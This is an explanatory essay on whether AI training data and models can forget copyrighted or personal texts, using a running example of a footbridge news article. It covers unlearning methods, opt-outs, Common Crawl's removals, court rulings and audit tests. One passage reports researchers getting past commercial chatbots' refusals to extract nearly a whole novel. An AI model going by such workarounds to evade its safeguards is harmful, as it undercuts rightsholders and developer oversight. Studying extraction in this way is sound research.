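The researchers had the classifier forget 5,000 pictures, then measured its accuracy on the 4,575 retained pictures most similar to them. With the older method, the classifier was 0.31 percentage points less accurate on these than a model retrained from scratch. The best version of the new method that still forgot properly cut the gap to 0.04 points. That is a drop from about 14 extra mistakes to 2, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten versions did worse on this measure than the older method, and two others preserved accuracy on the similar pictures almost perfectly but forgot too little. The idea is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

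It also conflicts with the larger forget sets of Xu and colleagues. The newspaper may want the seven retellings of the footbridge article in the forget set, while their authors want them protected. A similarity score can't settle this because it measures only how close two items are, not whether one was copied from the other or who has a right to it.

The two aims still conflict when combined in one loss. If the forget set contains paraphrases of the article and the retain set contains the seven retellings, one part of the loss lowers the probability of the same facts and phrases that the other part raises. Increasing α preserves more of both the other writers' work and the newspaper's. The developer first has to decide whether the request covers the newspaper's wording or everything the article reported.

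### Blocking the output instead

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the weights alone and controlling what the model outputs, as most developers already do. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that researchers should make controlling outputs the main goal of unlearning. They think a person should prefer a model that trained on their data but has a certified limit on how often it reveals that data over a model that never trained on it but might still reveal it.

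They argue, in part, that similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. If a model multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, then changing b by a small amount δ changes the output by a · δ · x, which is large whenever a is large. An edited model could therefore have nearly the same weights as a retrained one and still behave differently. They also note that a developer could forge a record of a training run that reaches the same weights without using the disputed data. Duplicates make this easy, because a training step on an exact repost has the same effect as a step on the original.

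Alkhatib and colleagues look to a statistical method called conformal prediction for the kind of guarantee they want. To apply it to the footbridge article, a developer could collect 99 outputs that people have identified as copies and use a filter to score each for its similarity to the original. The developer would then block any output that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 99. If the next copy comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it scores lowest and gets through is at most 1%. This limit holds regardless of which model produced the text or how it was trained.

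A stronger guarantee requires a larger collection of example copies. For the chance of a copy getting through to be as low as one in a million, the developer would need 999,999 examples. Even a 1% limit would let through up to 10,000 copies if users prompted the model to produce a million.

Paraphrases are a bigger difficulty. If the 99 examples are all nearly word for word, the guarantee does not cover a retelling or a translation, and a user trying to get past the filter can ask for one. The developer could add paraphrases to the examples, but their similarity scores would be much lower, so the threshold would drop. The filter would then also block independent reports about the same bridge, and perhaps a resident's question about why it closed.

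Copyright law may also require more than blocking close copies. Scharrenberg and Sun argue that safeguards against literal copying are not enough in the European Union, where a text can infringe by being substantially similar in features such as plot and character. They also describe *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights are themselves a reproduction. If other courts agree, a developer that blocks every output containing a lyric could still be infringing, because the copy would remain in the weights.

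## Which copies does a removal request or opt-out reach?

A removal request usually covers only the web addresses it lists, and most opt-outs cover only the site that issues them. Crawlers can still collect reposts on other sites. Even for a listed address, a request may stop future collection without deleting the copies that archives and developers already hold.

### Opting out by address

Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. To keep out CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, a newspaper needs two lines in the file, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every page. A crawler can ignore the request.

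Common Crawl describes opt-out protocols as a way for webmasters to state their preferences. This leaves the choice to whoever runs the site, who may not own the works on it. The newspaper can opt its own page out of crawling, but the six mirrors and nine reposts of the footbridge article are on sites with their own robots.txt files. If those sites allow crawling, 15 of the 16 full copies remain available to crawlers. A songwriter whose lyrics appear only on fan sites has no page of their own to opt out.

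The file also applies only to future visits. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that blocking a crawler doesn't remove the pages Common Crawl has been storing and publishing regularly since 2013. A developer can apply current opt-outs to data collected earlier, as the makers of the Swiss language model Apertus did with their web crawl, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. This solves the timing problem, but a filter that removes sites because they opted out will still keep a copy reposted on a site that didn't.

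The legal force of an opt-out depends on the country. In the United States, Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, accused OpenAI of unlawfully bypassing its instructions to bots. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), he found that Ziff Davis had not shown that such instructions count as a technological barrier to access under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. He did not decide whether copying the articles infringed copyright.

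European Union law gives opt-outs more weight. It lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated bulk analysis) unless the rightsholder has opted out in a machine-readable way. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, cite a 2024 Hamburg case about the image dataset LAION as confirming that developers must respect these opt-outs. The case is weaker support than they suggest, because LAION won under a separate exception for scientific research.

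### Opting out by work

The alternative is to identify the work itself. A content fingerprint is a code computed from a text, picture or recording, so anyone with a copy can compute it without knowing where the copy came from. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is a published standard for such codes, and it gives similar files similar codes.

The European Commission has funded a test of this approach called CommonsDB. Open Future, which leads the project, describes a prototype registry of public domain and openly licensed works that uses ISCC codes. The registry covered 6.5 million works by the project's final conference in September 2026, according to Common Crawl, whose staff attended. One prototype tool computes a picture's code before someone uploads it and checks whether the registry already lists it.

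CommonsDB records works that people may use freely, but a registry of opt-outs could work the same way. A developer would compute a code for every item in a dataset and remove those whose codes match an entry in the registry, whatever site they came from.

EU bodies have encouraged both approaches without choosing between them. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to following robots.txt and respecting other established machine-readable opt-outs, whether these attach to a location or to the work. An official from the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) opened the CommonsDB conference, according to the agenda in Open Future's *CommonsDB Final Conference*. The EUIPO has also pushed for "federated copyright infrastructure", according to Common Crawl's summary. The office's support for registries is in principle only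 and doesn't oblige developers to check one.

A text fingerprint would reach many more copies than an address does. In the footbridge example, once the developer had stripped out menus and comments, a good fingerprint might match 21 of the 40 pages: the original, the mirrors, the reposts and the five fuzzy duplicates. Like deduplication, it would probably miss most of the excerpts, paraphrases and translations.

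A match also doesn't show who has the right to decide whether a copy is used. Hundreds of publishers may have paid to carry a news agency's story, and some may want AI developers to use their pages. If anyone could register a fingerprint, a false claim could remove someone else's work from every dataset whose developers checked the registry.

Publishers can also put a copyright notice or an opt-out in the page itself, where it may be copied along with the work. But software that extracts the main text of a page can discard it. News publishers suing OpenAI allege that its extractors removed copyright notices from over 99% of the articles in their case, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026). The court has not ruled on this. If the allegation is true, the extractors probably also removed any opt-out written beside the notice.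 A developer could still compute a fingerprint from the remaining text.

### What Common Crawl removed

The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove the articles it had already collected. The newspaper later counted at least 16 million unique records from its websites in the archive. In November 2023, a *Times* spokesperson said that Common Crawl had complied.

The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers and other rightsholders, began asking Common Crawl to remove its members' content in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of it was gone from "the data archive". Other publishers heard that removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%.

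In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that large quantities of these articles were still in the archive. Reisner had examined the archive directly, and based on its file timestamps, no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. According to PPC Land's account of the investigation, Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced similar false results. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its articles were gone.

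Common Crawl's director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) and denied misleading anyone. He explained that the archive consists of WARC files, a format libraries also use, and that nobody can edit these after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools and indexes. He wrote that a "no captures" result reflects how the index works, not what is in storage.

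In both accounts, the old files still contain the articles, which is what matters most to a publisher. The accounts differ on whether Common Crawl was honest about it. Skrenta's explanation accounts for the search results but not the percentages. If articles cannot be deleted from the files, it is unclear what was half complete in December 2024. Common Crawl may have been counting addresses hidden from the index, but Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the figures came from.

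BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy foundation, asked Common Crawl to remove over two million news articles. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported in November 2025 that Common Crawl was removing them from its database, but BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that Common Crawl made them "inaccessible". That word would also be accurate if Common Crawl had only hidden the articles' addresses in an index and left the text in its files.

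Deletion may also be possible, though difficult. Common Crawl could write new files without the disputed pages and withdraw the old ones, but this would be a huge job for an archive of many petabytes and would break references that researchers rely on. In *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter dated 29 April, the publishers' trade body News Media Alliance points out that Common Crawl's terms of use reserve the right to remove any content at any time. It also complains that some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for a removal.

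*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Digital Content Next alleges that Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying, then said after long delays that it had been unable to comply because of the cost of solving the technical problems. The trade body demands that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already has. It also argues that copyright law doesn't require owners to opt out.

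### A list of domain names

Common Crawl has also responded by publishing the requests. In September 2025, it launched an opt-out registry listing every legal request it had received (Common Crawl, 2025). It did this to alert people who use the archive, many of whom did not know that publishers had objected. A developer could use the list to filter old crawls, which would achieve much of what deletion would.

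The registry helps only if developers consult it, and the News Media Alliance doubts that many will. Its letter describes the registry as one of 27 links at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, with no instruction against using the listed publishers' content. The Alliance asked for such an instruction and for terms that prohibit AI uses.

It also asked to add the sites of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, as Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported. The attached list consists almost entirely of domain names. The BBC gave five, and CherryRoad Media, which owns small local newspapers, gave more than 100. A developer who removed every one of those domains would still have any BBC article that someone had reposted on a blog.

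Skrenta told Reisner something similar about *The Atlantic*, saying, "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." As a reply to a copyright complaint, this overlooks the difference between reporting the same facts and copying the same words, but it is a fair description of the archive.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* in June that Common Crawl was continuing to develop the registry, but did not mention deletions. Since then, Common Crawl has announced a new crawl on its blog every month, most recently one of 2.2 billion pages in November, but has not announced there that it deleted any articles from the old files. Common Crawl has also put a second copy of its April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets and models, so any later deletion from that crawl would have to cover both copies.

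### Datasets already made from the archive

Developers usually train on filtered versions of Common Crawl. PPC Land counts more than 50 of these besides C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and reports that people have downloaded them tens of millions of times. Each download is a separate copy that Common Crawl cannot delete. If Common Crawl removed the footbridge article from its own archive, the article would stay in every derived dataset that includes it until the people holding copies removed it too.

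In 2024, the copyright group BREIN persuaded the person offering a Dutch dataset to take it off a download site (Sterling, 2024, *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*). According to BREIN, the dataset was the largest for training models in Dutch and held illegal copies of tens of thousands of books, along with news text and film subtitles. A developer had already used it to train a language model, GEITje-7B, which BREIN had to get taken offline separately in January 2025. BREIN then got a second Dutch model, trained on unlicensed books and news, taken offline. These takedowns stopped new downloads from the original pages but could not remove files that people had already saved.

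A developer may also have obtained the same article from a different supplier. The news publishers' brief against OpenAI alleges that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing search index between 2019 and 2022, and then secretly ran a crawler for OpenAI. In November 2026 the *New York Times* and several regional newspapers accused the browser company Brave of selling scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If these allegations are correct, a newspaper's pages could still be in the training data even if Common Crawl granted all of the newspaper's requests.

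### OpenAI's reply to the *Times*

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it presented examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the examples seemed to come from old articles that had "proliferated on multiple third-party websites" (quoted in TechYes' *Openai nyt lawsuit fair use ai copyright*). The company also said it had tried to reduce such output and that the *Times* had refused to share its examples before suing.

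The reply plausibly explains why the models memorized those articles, because repetition strongly affects memorization. OpenAI could support it by counting the copies of each article in its training data and showing that the articles the models reproduced had unusually many.

It could also serve as a defense for a developer accused of ignoring an opt-out. A developer might skip every page on nytimes.com and still unintentionally train on thousands of reposted *Times* articles. It also suggests that removing the newspaper's own pages would not have prevented the output.

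The spread of an article across many sites doesn't excuse copying it. Copyright protects the article wherever it appears, and a blogger who reposts it without permission can't authorize anyone else to use it. Even a site that paid to republish the article may have no right to license it for training. Anyone who collects web data can expect popular articles to be reposted, and a developer who knows this has more reason to look for duplicates.

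It is also unclear from the reply how many copies came from the *Times* itself. Tobitt notes that, according to the lawsuit, Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the archive held millions of pages from the newspaper's sites. The publishers also allege in their brief that an OpenAI researcher told co-founder Greg Brockman about a way around the *Times* paywall. Reposts and direct copying could both have contributed, and the examples of output are not enough to distinguish them.

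The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) maintains that the models themselves contain copies of its articles. In September 2026, both sides in the case asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one per 830,000 logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken.

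Few users type the opening of an old news story and ask for the rest, so a low count in ordinary chats is weak evidence about what a model has memorized. The number of articles copied before training is also weak evidence of memorization, but it bears on whether that copying was lawful.

### What courts and regulators require

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the case about song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that it does, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover such copies. This first-instance judgment was not final when issued. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model did not store the pictures it was trained on. The two courts applied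 different laws to different kinds of model, so their rulings can coexist for now.

The Munich ruling has the clearest consequences for duplicates. Popular lyrics appear on many websites that the songwriters don't run, but the court was concerned with the lyrics in the model, not the pages that supplied them. On that reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model learned a song from someone else's site. Removing the lyrics from the model could then require finding those other pages, although the court was not asked how thorough the search must be. None of these cases has produced an order to find and delete copies that other people posted.

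Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that infringement is complete once a developer makes an unauthorized copy, just as returning stolen goods doesn't undo a theft. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, they say, deleting the data or unlearning the work might reduce the damages but could not cancel the liability. For the footbridge article, this would mean that each repost the developer downloaded was a separate act of copying, and that deleting the newspaper's page would not resolve the developer's liability for the reposts.

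The argument depends on the premise that training without permission is infringement, which is still in dispute. It relies partly on *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), where an American judge refused to excuse a library of pirated books. But the same judge held that using books to train a language model was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission.

Privacy law comes closer to a duty that covers other people's copies. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that has published personal data and must erase it also has to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants copies and links erased. What counts as reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The organisation does not have to make the others comply.

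This could help the council clerk, whose name is personal data, more than the newspaper. But the clerk's request might still fail, because the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression that can protect news reports. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that when a company has processed data unlawfully, regulators may order it to delete the training dataset or the model itself. Deleting the model would remove what it had learned from every copy, but the developer's next model could still learn the same accusation from the retellings that remain online.

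## How can a claim that a work has been removed be tested?

When a developer says the footbridge article is gone, the newspaper first needs to know which of the four meanings of "forgotten" the developer intends. Each meaning requires different evidence, and copies of the article can make any of the tests unreliable.

| Claim | Best evidence | Who holds it | How copies mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
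| The listed file is gone from the data | The stored files and training records | The developer | The model can recite the article after learning it from a repost |
| Every copy is gone from the data | A search of the final training data under a stated rule | The developer, or anyone if the data are public | Altered copies escape a search for exact text |
| The model is as if it had never seen the work | A comparison with models or texts known to be free of it | Mostly the developer | Copies in the comparison material make a model that remembers look normal |
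| The model no longer outputs the work | Repeated attempts to extract it | Anyone who can use the model | The model can copy the text from the tester's own prompt |

The newspaper can usually run only the last of these tests by itself.

### Is the file gone?

An auditor can test a claim that a work has been removed by searching the developer's storage, including backups and any datasets made from the original one. The search has to cover the files themselves, because pages missing from an index can still be in storage, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* found at Common Crawl.

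A developer that has deleted its copy of a work may still be using a model trained on it. To show otherwise, the developer might offer a training log that lists the batch of examples used at each step. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) shows that such a log can be forged. Two batches with the same gradient produce the same new weights, so a developer who trained on one can write the other in the log, and an auditor who repeats the step will get a matching result. The forger would ordinarily have to search for a batch whose gradient is close enough, but when a mirror site carries an identical copy of the work, the forger can list that copy instead.

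The same final weights can result from training with or without the newspaper's page, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the developer used it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only offer evidence that it ran a particular unlearning procedure, one designed for outsiders to inspect.

Forging matters most when a developer has to answer an accusation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a developer who wants to refute a membership test and controls both the model and the training data. The accuser has no independent record to compare with the developer's log. The developer can publish a hash of the complete training set before training begins, which makes it harder to change the list later. But even an accurate log would not help the newspaper much if the model had learned the same 900 words from a mirror.

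### Is every copy gone?

A claim to have removed "every copy" of a work is too vague to test until the developer says how similar a text must be to count as a copy. One option is the distance rule in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al.), which counts a passage as a member of the training data if the data contain any passage of the same length within a distance ε of it.

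Suppose the passage is 50 tokens long and the distance counts token edits. With ε = 5, a scan with three misread tokens makes the passage a member. An extra token in the middle of a copy counts as two edits, one for the added token and one for the token it pushes off the end.

A passage is a non-member of the training data only if the data contain no near-duplicate of it, so deleting the passage itself is not enough. The developer can then make a claim that someone with the data can check, such as "no 50-token passage of the article has a match within five edits."

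An exact search would not support a claim that a work has been removed, because it misses copies with small changes. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in the Pile also had at least one fuzzy duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. One passage in ten had as many fuzzy duplicates as exact ones.

Even so, a developer can meet the definition in full while keeping all nine paraphrases and translations of the footbridge article.

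### Why the comparison needs unseen texts

Someone without access to the training data may turn to membership inference and check whether the model predicts the article unusually well. "Unusually" requires a baseline. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot get a reliable one for an arbitrary text. What matters is the false positive rate:

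false positive rate = P(the test reports training on the text | the model trained without it)

The newspaper could only measure this directly by training many versions of the model without the article and counting how many fail the test. It can't do that for a commercial model, so testers compare the article with texts they believe the model wasn't trained on.

Zhang and colleagues find problems with the usual choices of comparison articles. Articles published after the developer collected its data are probably new to the model, but they describe new events, and that alone could make them harder to predict. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this difference but limits the test to texts from that short period. The developer may also have collected the newspaper's pages much earlier than the cutoff.

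Unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, even though they cover the same subject as the published work in a similar style. The final version is usually more polished, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include the name in reviews, news stories and fan pages. Comparing versions of the text with each name would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

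Near-duplicates cause a more direct error. If the developer deletes only the newspaper's page and retrains, the page looks unseen, but the model has still learned its words from the reposts. Even if only the fuzzy duplicates remained, the article could still count as a member of the training data at ε = 5. A tester who used it as an example of unseen text would mistake signs of memorization for normal results on unseen text.

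In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership tests frequently mistake items that merely resemble training data for training data. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which of them it was trained on. A test could therefore correctly show that the model memorized the footbridge article even if the newspaper's page was not in the training data.

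This also explains why researchers disagree about the experiment in which retrained models completed deleted passages. Some take such results as a sign that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object that the data still contained near-duplicates of the supposedly unseen passages, so completing them was still memorization.

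### Comparing like with like

Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison. The tester collects N control texts that the model has not seen and that resemble the target in source, format and length. Each text gets a score, such as the probability that the model continues it correctly. The tester then calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target) / (N + 1)

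An unseen text of the same kind would get a p-value of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for the output filter. With 99 controls, the article reaches 0.01 only if it scores higher than all of them.

The researchers tried this on OLMo 2, a language model with 32 billion weights and public training data. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from later entries. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The only later passage that the model completed at this length had a source in the training data.

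For whole books, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 70B's predictions for an older book with its predictions for a newer one by the same author. Even the newer books contained some older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly been trained on. The researchers removed such quotations before setting the threshold.

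Leaving them in would have raised the threshold and made memorization harder to prove. Researchers consider that a cautious error when they want to show memorization. In a removal audit, the same error favours the developer, because the footbridge article looks normal beside other texts that the model remembers. An auditor should therefore search for near-duplicates of the controls as carefully as for near-duplicates of the article.

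The threshold for a 50-token continuation ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It had memorized almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this memorized text would never appear in an output test. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a tester could expect to extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. A developer could suppress those passages and leave most of the detectable memorized text in place.

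Even this comparison can only count against a removal claim, because a score below the threshold doesn't show that the passage is gone.

### Traces inside the model

A developer can also compare the edited model's internal activity with that of models retrained without the disputed data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this with image classifiers that had to forget a whole category of pictures. They retrained ten models without that category and compared them with models edited by seven unlearning methods.

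They measured how similarly two models represent the same pictures with a score called centered kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each row of X holds one model's internal numbers for a picture, and each row of Y holds the other model's. XXᵀ records which pictures the first model treats as alike, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. A score of 1 means the two patterns match.

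On CIFAR-10, a method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero, as retraining did. But on pictures from that category, its CKA with the retrained models was 0.517, compared with 0.800 for an additional retrained model and 0.580 for the original model. By this measure, SCRUB had made the model less similar to the retrained models, even though its accuracy on the forgotten category matched theirs. On the same pictures, all seven methods fell outside the normal variation among retrained models.

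Yong and colleagues then trained the models on five pictures from the forgotten category. Seven of the ten retrained models relearned it, after 44 to 48 passes through the pictures. A model edited with a method called SSD needed only 25 to 35 passes, which suggests that it had kept some useful information. A model edited with another method, Amnesiac, did not relearn the category, even though its internal activity was very different from that of the retrained models. A mismatch in internal activity is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't always mean that the forgotten material is easy to recover.

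These experiments concern categories of pictures, so they can't show how well the method would detect one article in a language model. The method also depends on clean reference models. If the developer retrains them on the reposts, they will learn the footbridge article too, and the edited model can match them perfectly while still retaining it. A developer able to retrain ten clean language models could release one of them instead.

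### What extraction can show

Output tests are better at showing that a model has retained a work than that it has forgotten it. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in its prompt, it has almost certainly memorized that text.

In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues started a new test every ten characters, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. They measured how much of each book was covered by continuations above a chosen probability. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, coverage was 90.9% at a probability of at least 1%, and 43.3% at 50% or more. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 0.4%.

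Yet the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the collection that supplied the books. So if a developer reports low average memorization across its training data, the newspaper learns little about any one article. Test results also depend on prompt length, since longer prompts, up to 800 tokens, exposed passages that shorter ones had missed.

An honest developer can fail this kind of test. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues extracted four small parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These parts contained widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, and Phi 4 had probably learned the quotations from other sources. Similarly, a developer who had deleted the newspaper's page could fail a completion test on the footbridge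 article because the model had learned the text from reposts.

A developer who deleted nothing can pass a removal test if the system blocks its output. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the first Harry Potter book when asked, producing 76.8% and 70.3% of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that neither had memorized the book, but once the researchers got around the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of it.

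GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0% of the book. That could mean it had memorized little more, or that its safeguards worked better. The researchers used different settings for each chatbot, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the researchers' attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

### Matches that prove too little

A careless test can also lead people to accuse a developer on weak evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models given extra training could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some books, and possible plaintiffs wanted to cite it in court. Cooper (2026) objects to that paper in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

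The models had to expand detailed plot summaries into prose. The researchers generated 100 versions of each excerpt and counted every run of at least five words that matched anything in the book. Cooper points out that the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A capable model can easily write a five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorized it.

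The summaries also gave the models names, events and distinctive words. The researchers discarded five-word sequences that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still combine scattered words from a summary into a new match. Cooper argues that they should have run the same test on books published after the models were trained, to see how high an unseen book would score.

In one control, the extra training used synthetic stories in place of an author's real books, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. We can't tell from this how much of the score was false, because GPT-4o may have seen the novel during its original training. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but objects to adding up thousands of short matches and calling the total memorization.

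In a removal audit, a prompt that describes the padlock, the bridge and the missing inspection report could produce many short matches even from a model that was never trained on the article. A prompt that contains the article is even less useful, because the model can copy the text from the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages in its prompt, it copied 70.1% of those from its training data and 70.6% of those it had not been trained on.

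Accurate summaries are also weak evidence. Authors suing OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do this from Wikipedia and other pages about the books.

### Which copy did the model learn from?

Even if a tester extracted the footbridge article perfectly, the output would not show whether the model had learned it from the original, a mirror or a repost, because they all contain the same words. Cooper and colleagues treat a long match as evidence that the model memorized the text, whichever dataset it came from. Llama 3.1 was trained on Coates's book, but it also assigned high probabilities to the quotations that Phi 4 had memorized, and other copies of those quotations may have contributed to this result.

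If the model reproduces a misread word that appears in only one scan of the article, it probably learned at least part of the article from that scan or a copy of it. Publishers can create similar clues by planting a unique passage, called a copyright trap, in their pages.

The newspaper might add a random nine-digit number to each article and record it. Later, it can compare the model's predictions for that number with its predictions for other numbers that it could have chosen. If X is the set of possible numbers and the real one ranks among the top k, then Zhang and colleagues show that:

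false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

If a positive result requires the newspaper's number to rank in the top ten of a set of 1,000, the false positive rate would be at most 1%. This solves the problem with unpublished drafts, as long as the newspaper chose the number at random and nobody has a reason to write about it elsewhere.

A model may not memorize a number it sees only once, so earlier researchers used longer traps and repeated them up to 1,000 times, often in parts of the page that readers can't see. Deduplication can remove these exact repeats.

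Shilov and colleagues varied the traps slightly to avoid this. As in their canary experiments, they planted ten versions of each 100-token trap in a public-domain book, trained an existing model on the books, and tested whether planted traps were more familiar to the model than unplanted ones. The table gives the test's AUC score, where guessing again gets 0.5.

| Copies of each trap | AUC |
|---|---|
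| 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 exact | 0.90 |
| 10 with 4 tokens replaced in all but one | 0.87 |
| 10 with 32 tokens replaced in all but one | 0.68 |

Spreading the four replacements evenly through the trap broke up the long runs of matching text that deduplication looks for, with little effect on memorization. An AUC of 0.87 is too low to settle a dispute over one trap, but it would be more useful to a publisher that could combine results from hundreds of articles. The experiment also gave the model extra training on a small collection of books, which is an easier setting than a full web corpus.

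The six mirrors of the footbridge article would carry a trap placed in the page's hidden code, but a blog post pasted from the visible text probably would not. If the newspaper still detected the trap in the model after a removal, its own page or a mirror would probably have stayed in the data. Failing to detect the trap would prove little, because the software that extracts text from web pages may have discarded it. The newspaper also has to plant the trap before anyone collects the page, so it is too late for the copies already in circulation.

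### An audit of the footbridge article

Suppose the developer now agrees to let an independent auditor inspect the training data and to retrain the model from scratch.

The first step is to agree on what counts as a copy. Text on a page matches a 50-token passage of the article if the two differ by at most five token edits. The article has about 1,200 tokens, so it contains about 1,150 overlapping passages of that length. A page belongs to the cluster of copies if it contains a match for any of them.

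Comparing every passage with the whole corpus would take too long, but the auditor can search for short exact matches instead. Five edits split a 50-token passage into at most six unbroken pieces, which together contain at least 45 of its tokens. One piece must therefore be at least eight tokens long, since 45/6 = 7.5. The auditor can look up each of the article's 1,193 runs of eight tokens in an index, then count the edits around every hit. Unlike MinHash, this search cannot miss a copy that meets the rule, provided that the index covers all the training data.

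The search finds 29 of the 40 pages. A person then checks the matches, because an independent report could share a passage with the article by quoting the same council statement.

| Kind of copy | Pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original, mirrors and reposts | 16 | Removed |
| Fuzzy duplicates | 5 | Removed |
| Excerpts | 8 | Matching passages removed, other text kept |
| Paraphrases | 7 | Kept, because the wording differs too much |
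| Translations | 2 | Kept, because the search covers only the original language |
| Crops of the photograph | 2 | Kept, because a text search cannot find them |

After the deletions, the developer runs deduplication again, and the auditor repeats the search on the result. The second search catches any repost that the earlier deduplication discarded but the new one keeps. The developer publishes a hash of the final dataset and retrains the model on it.

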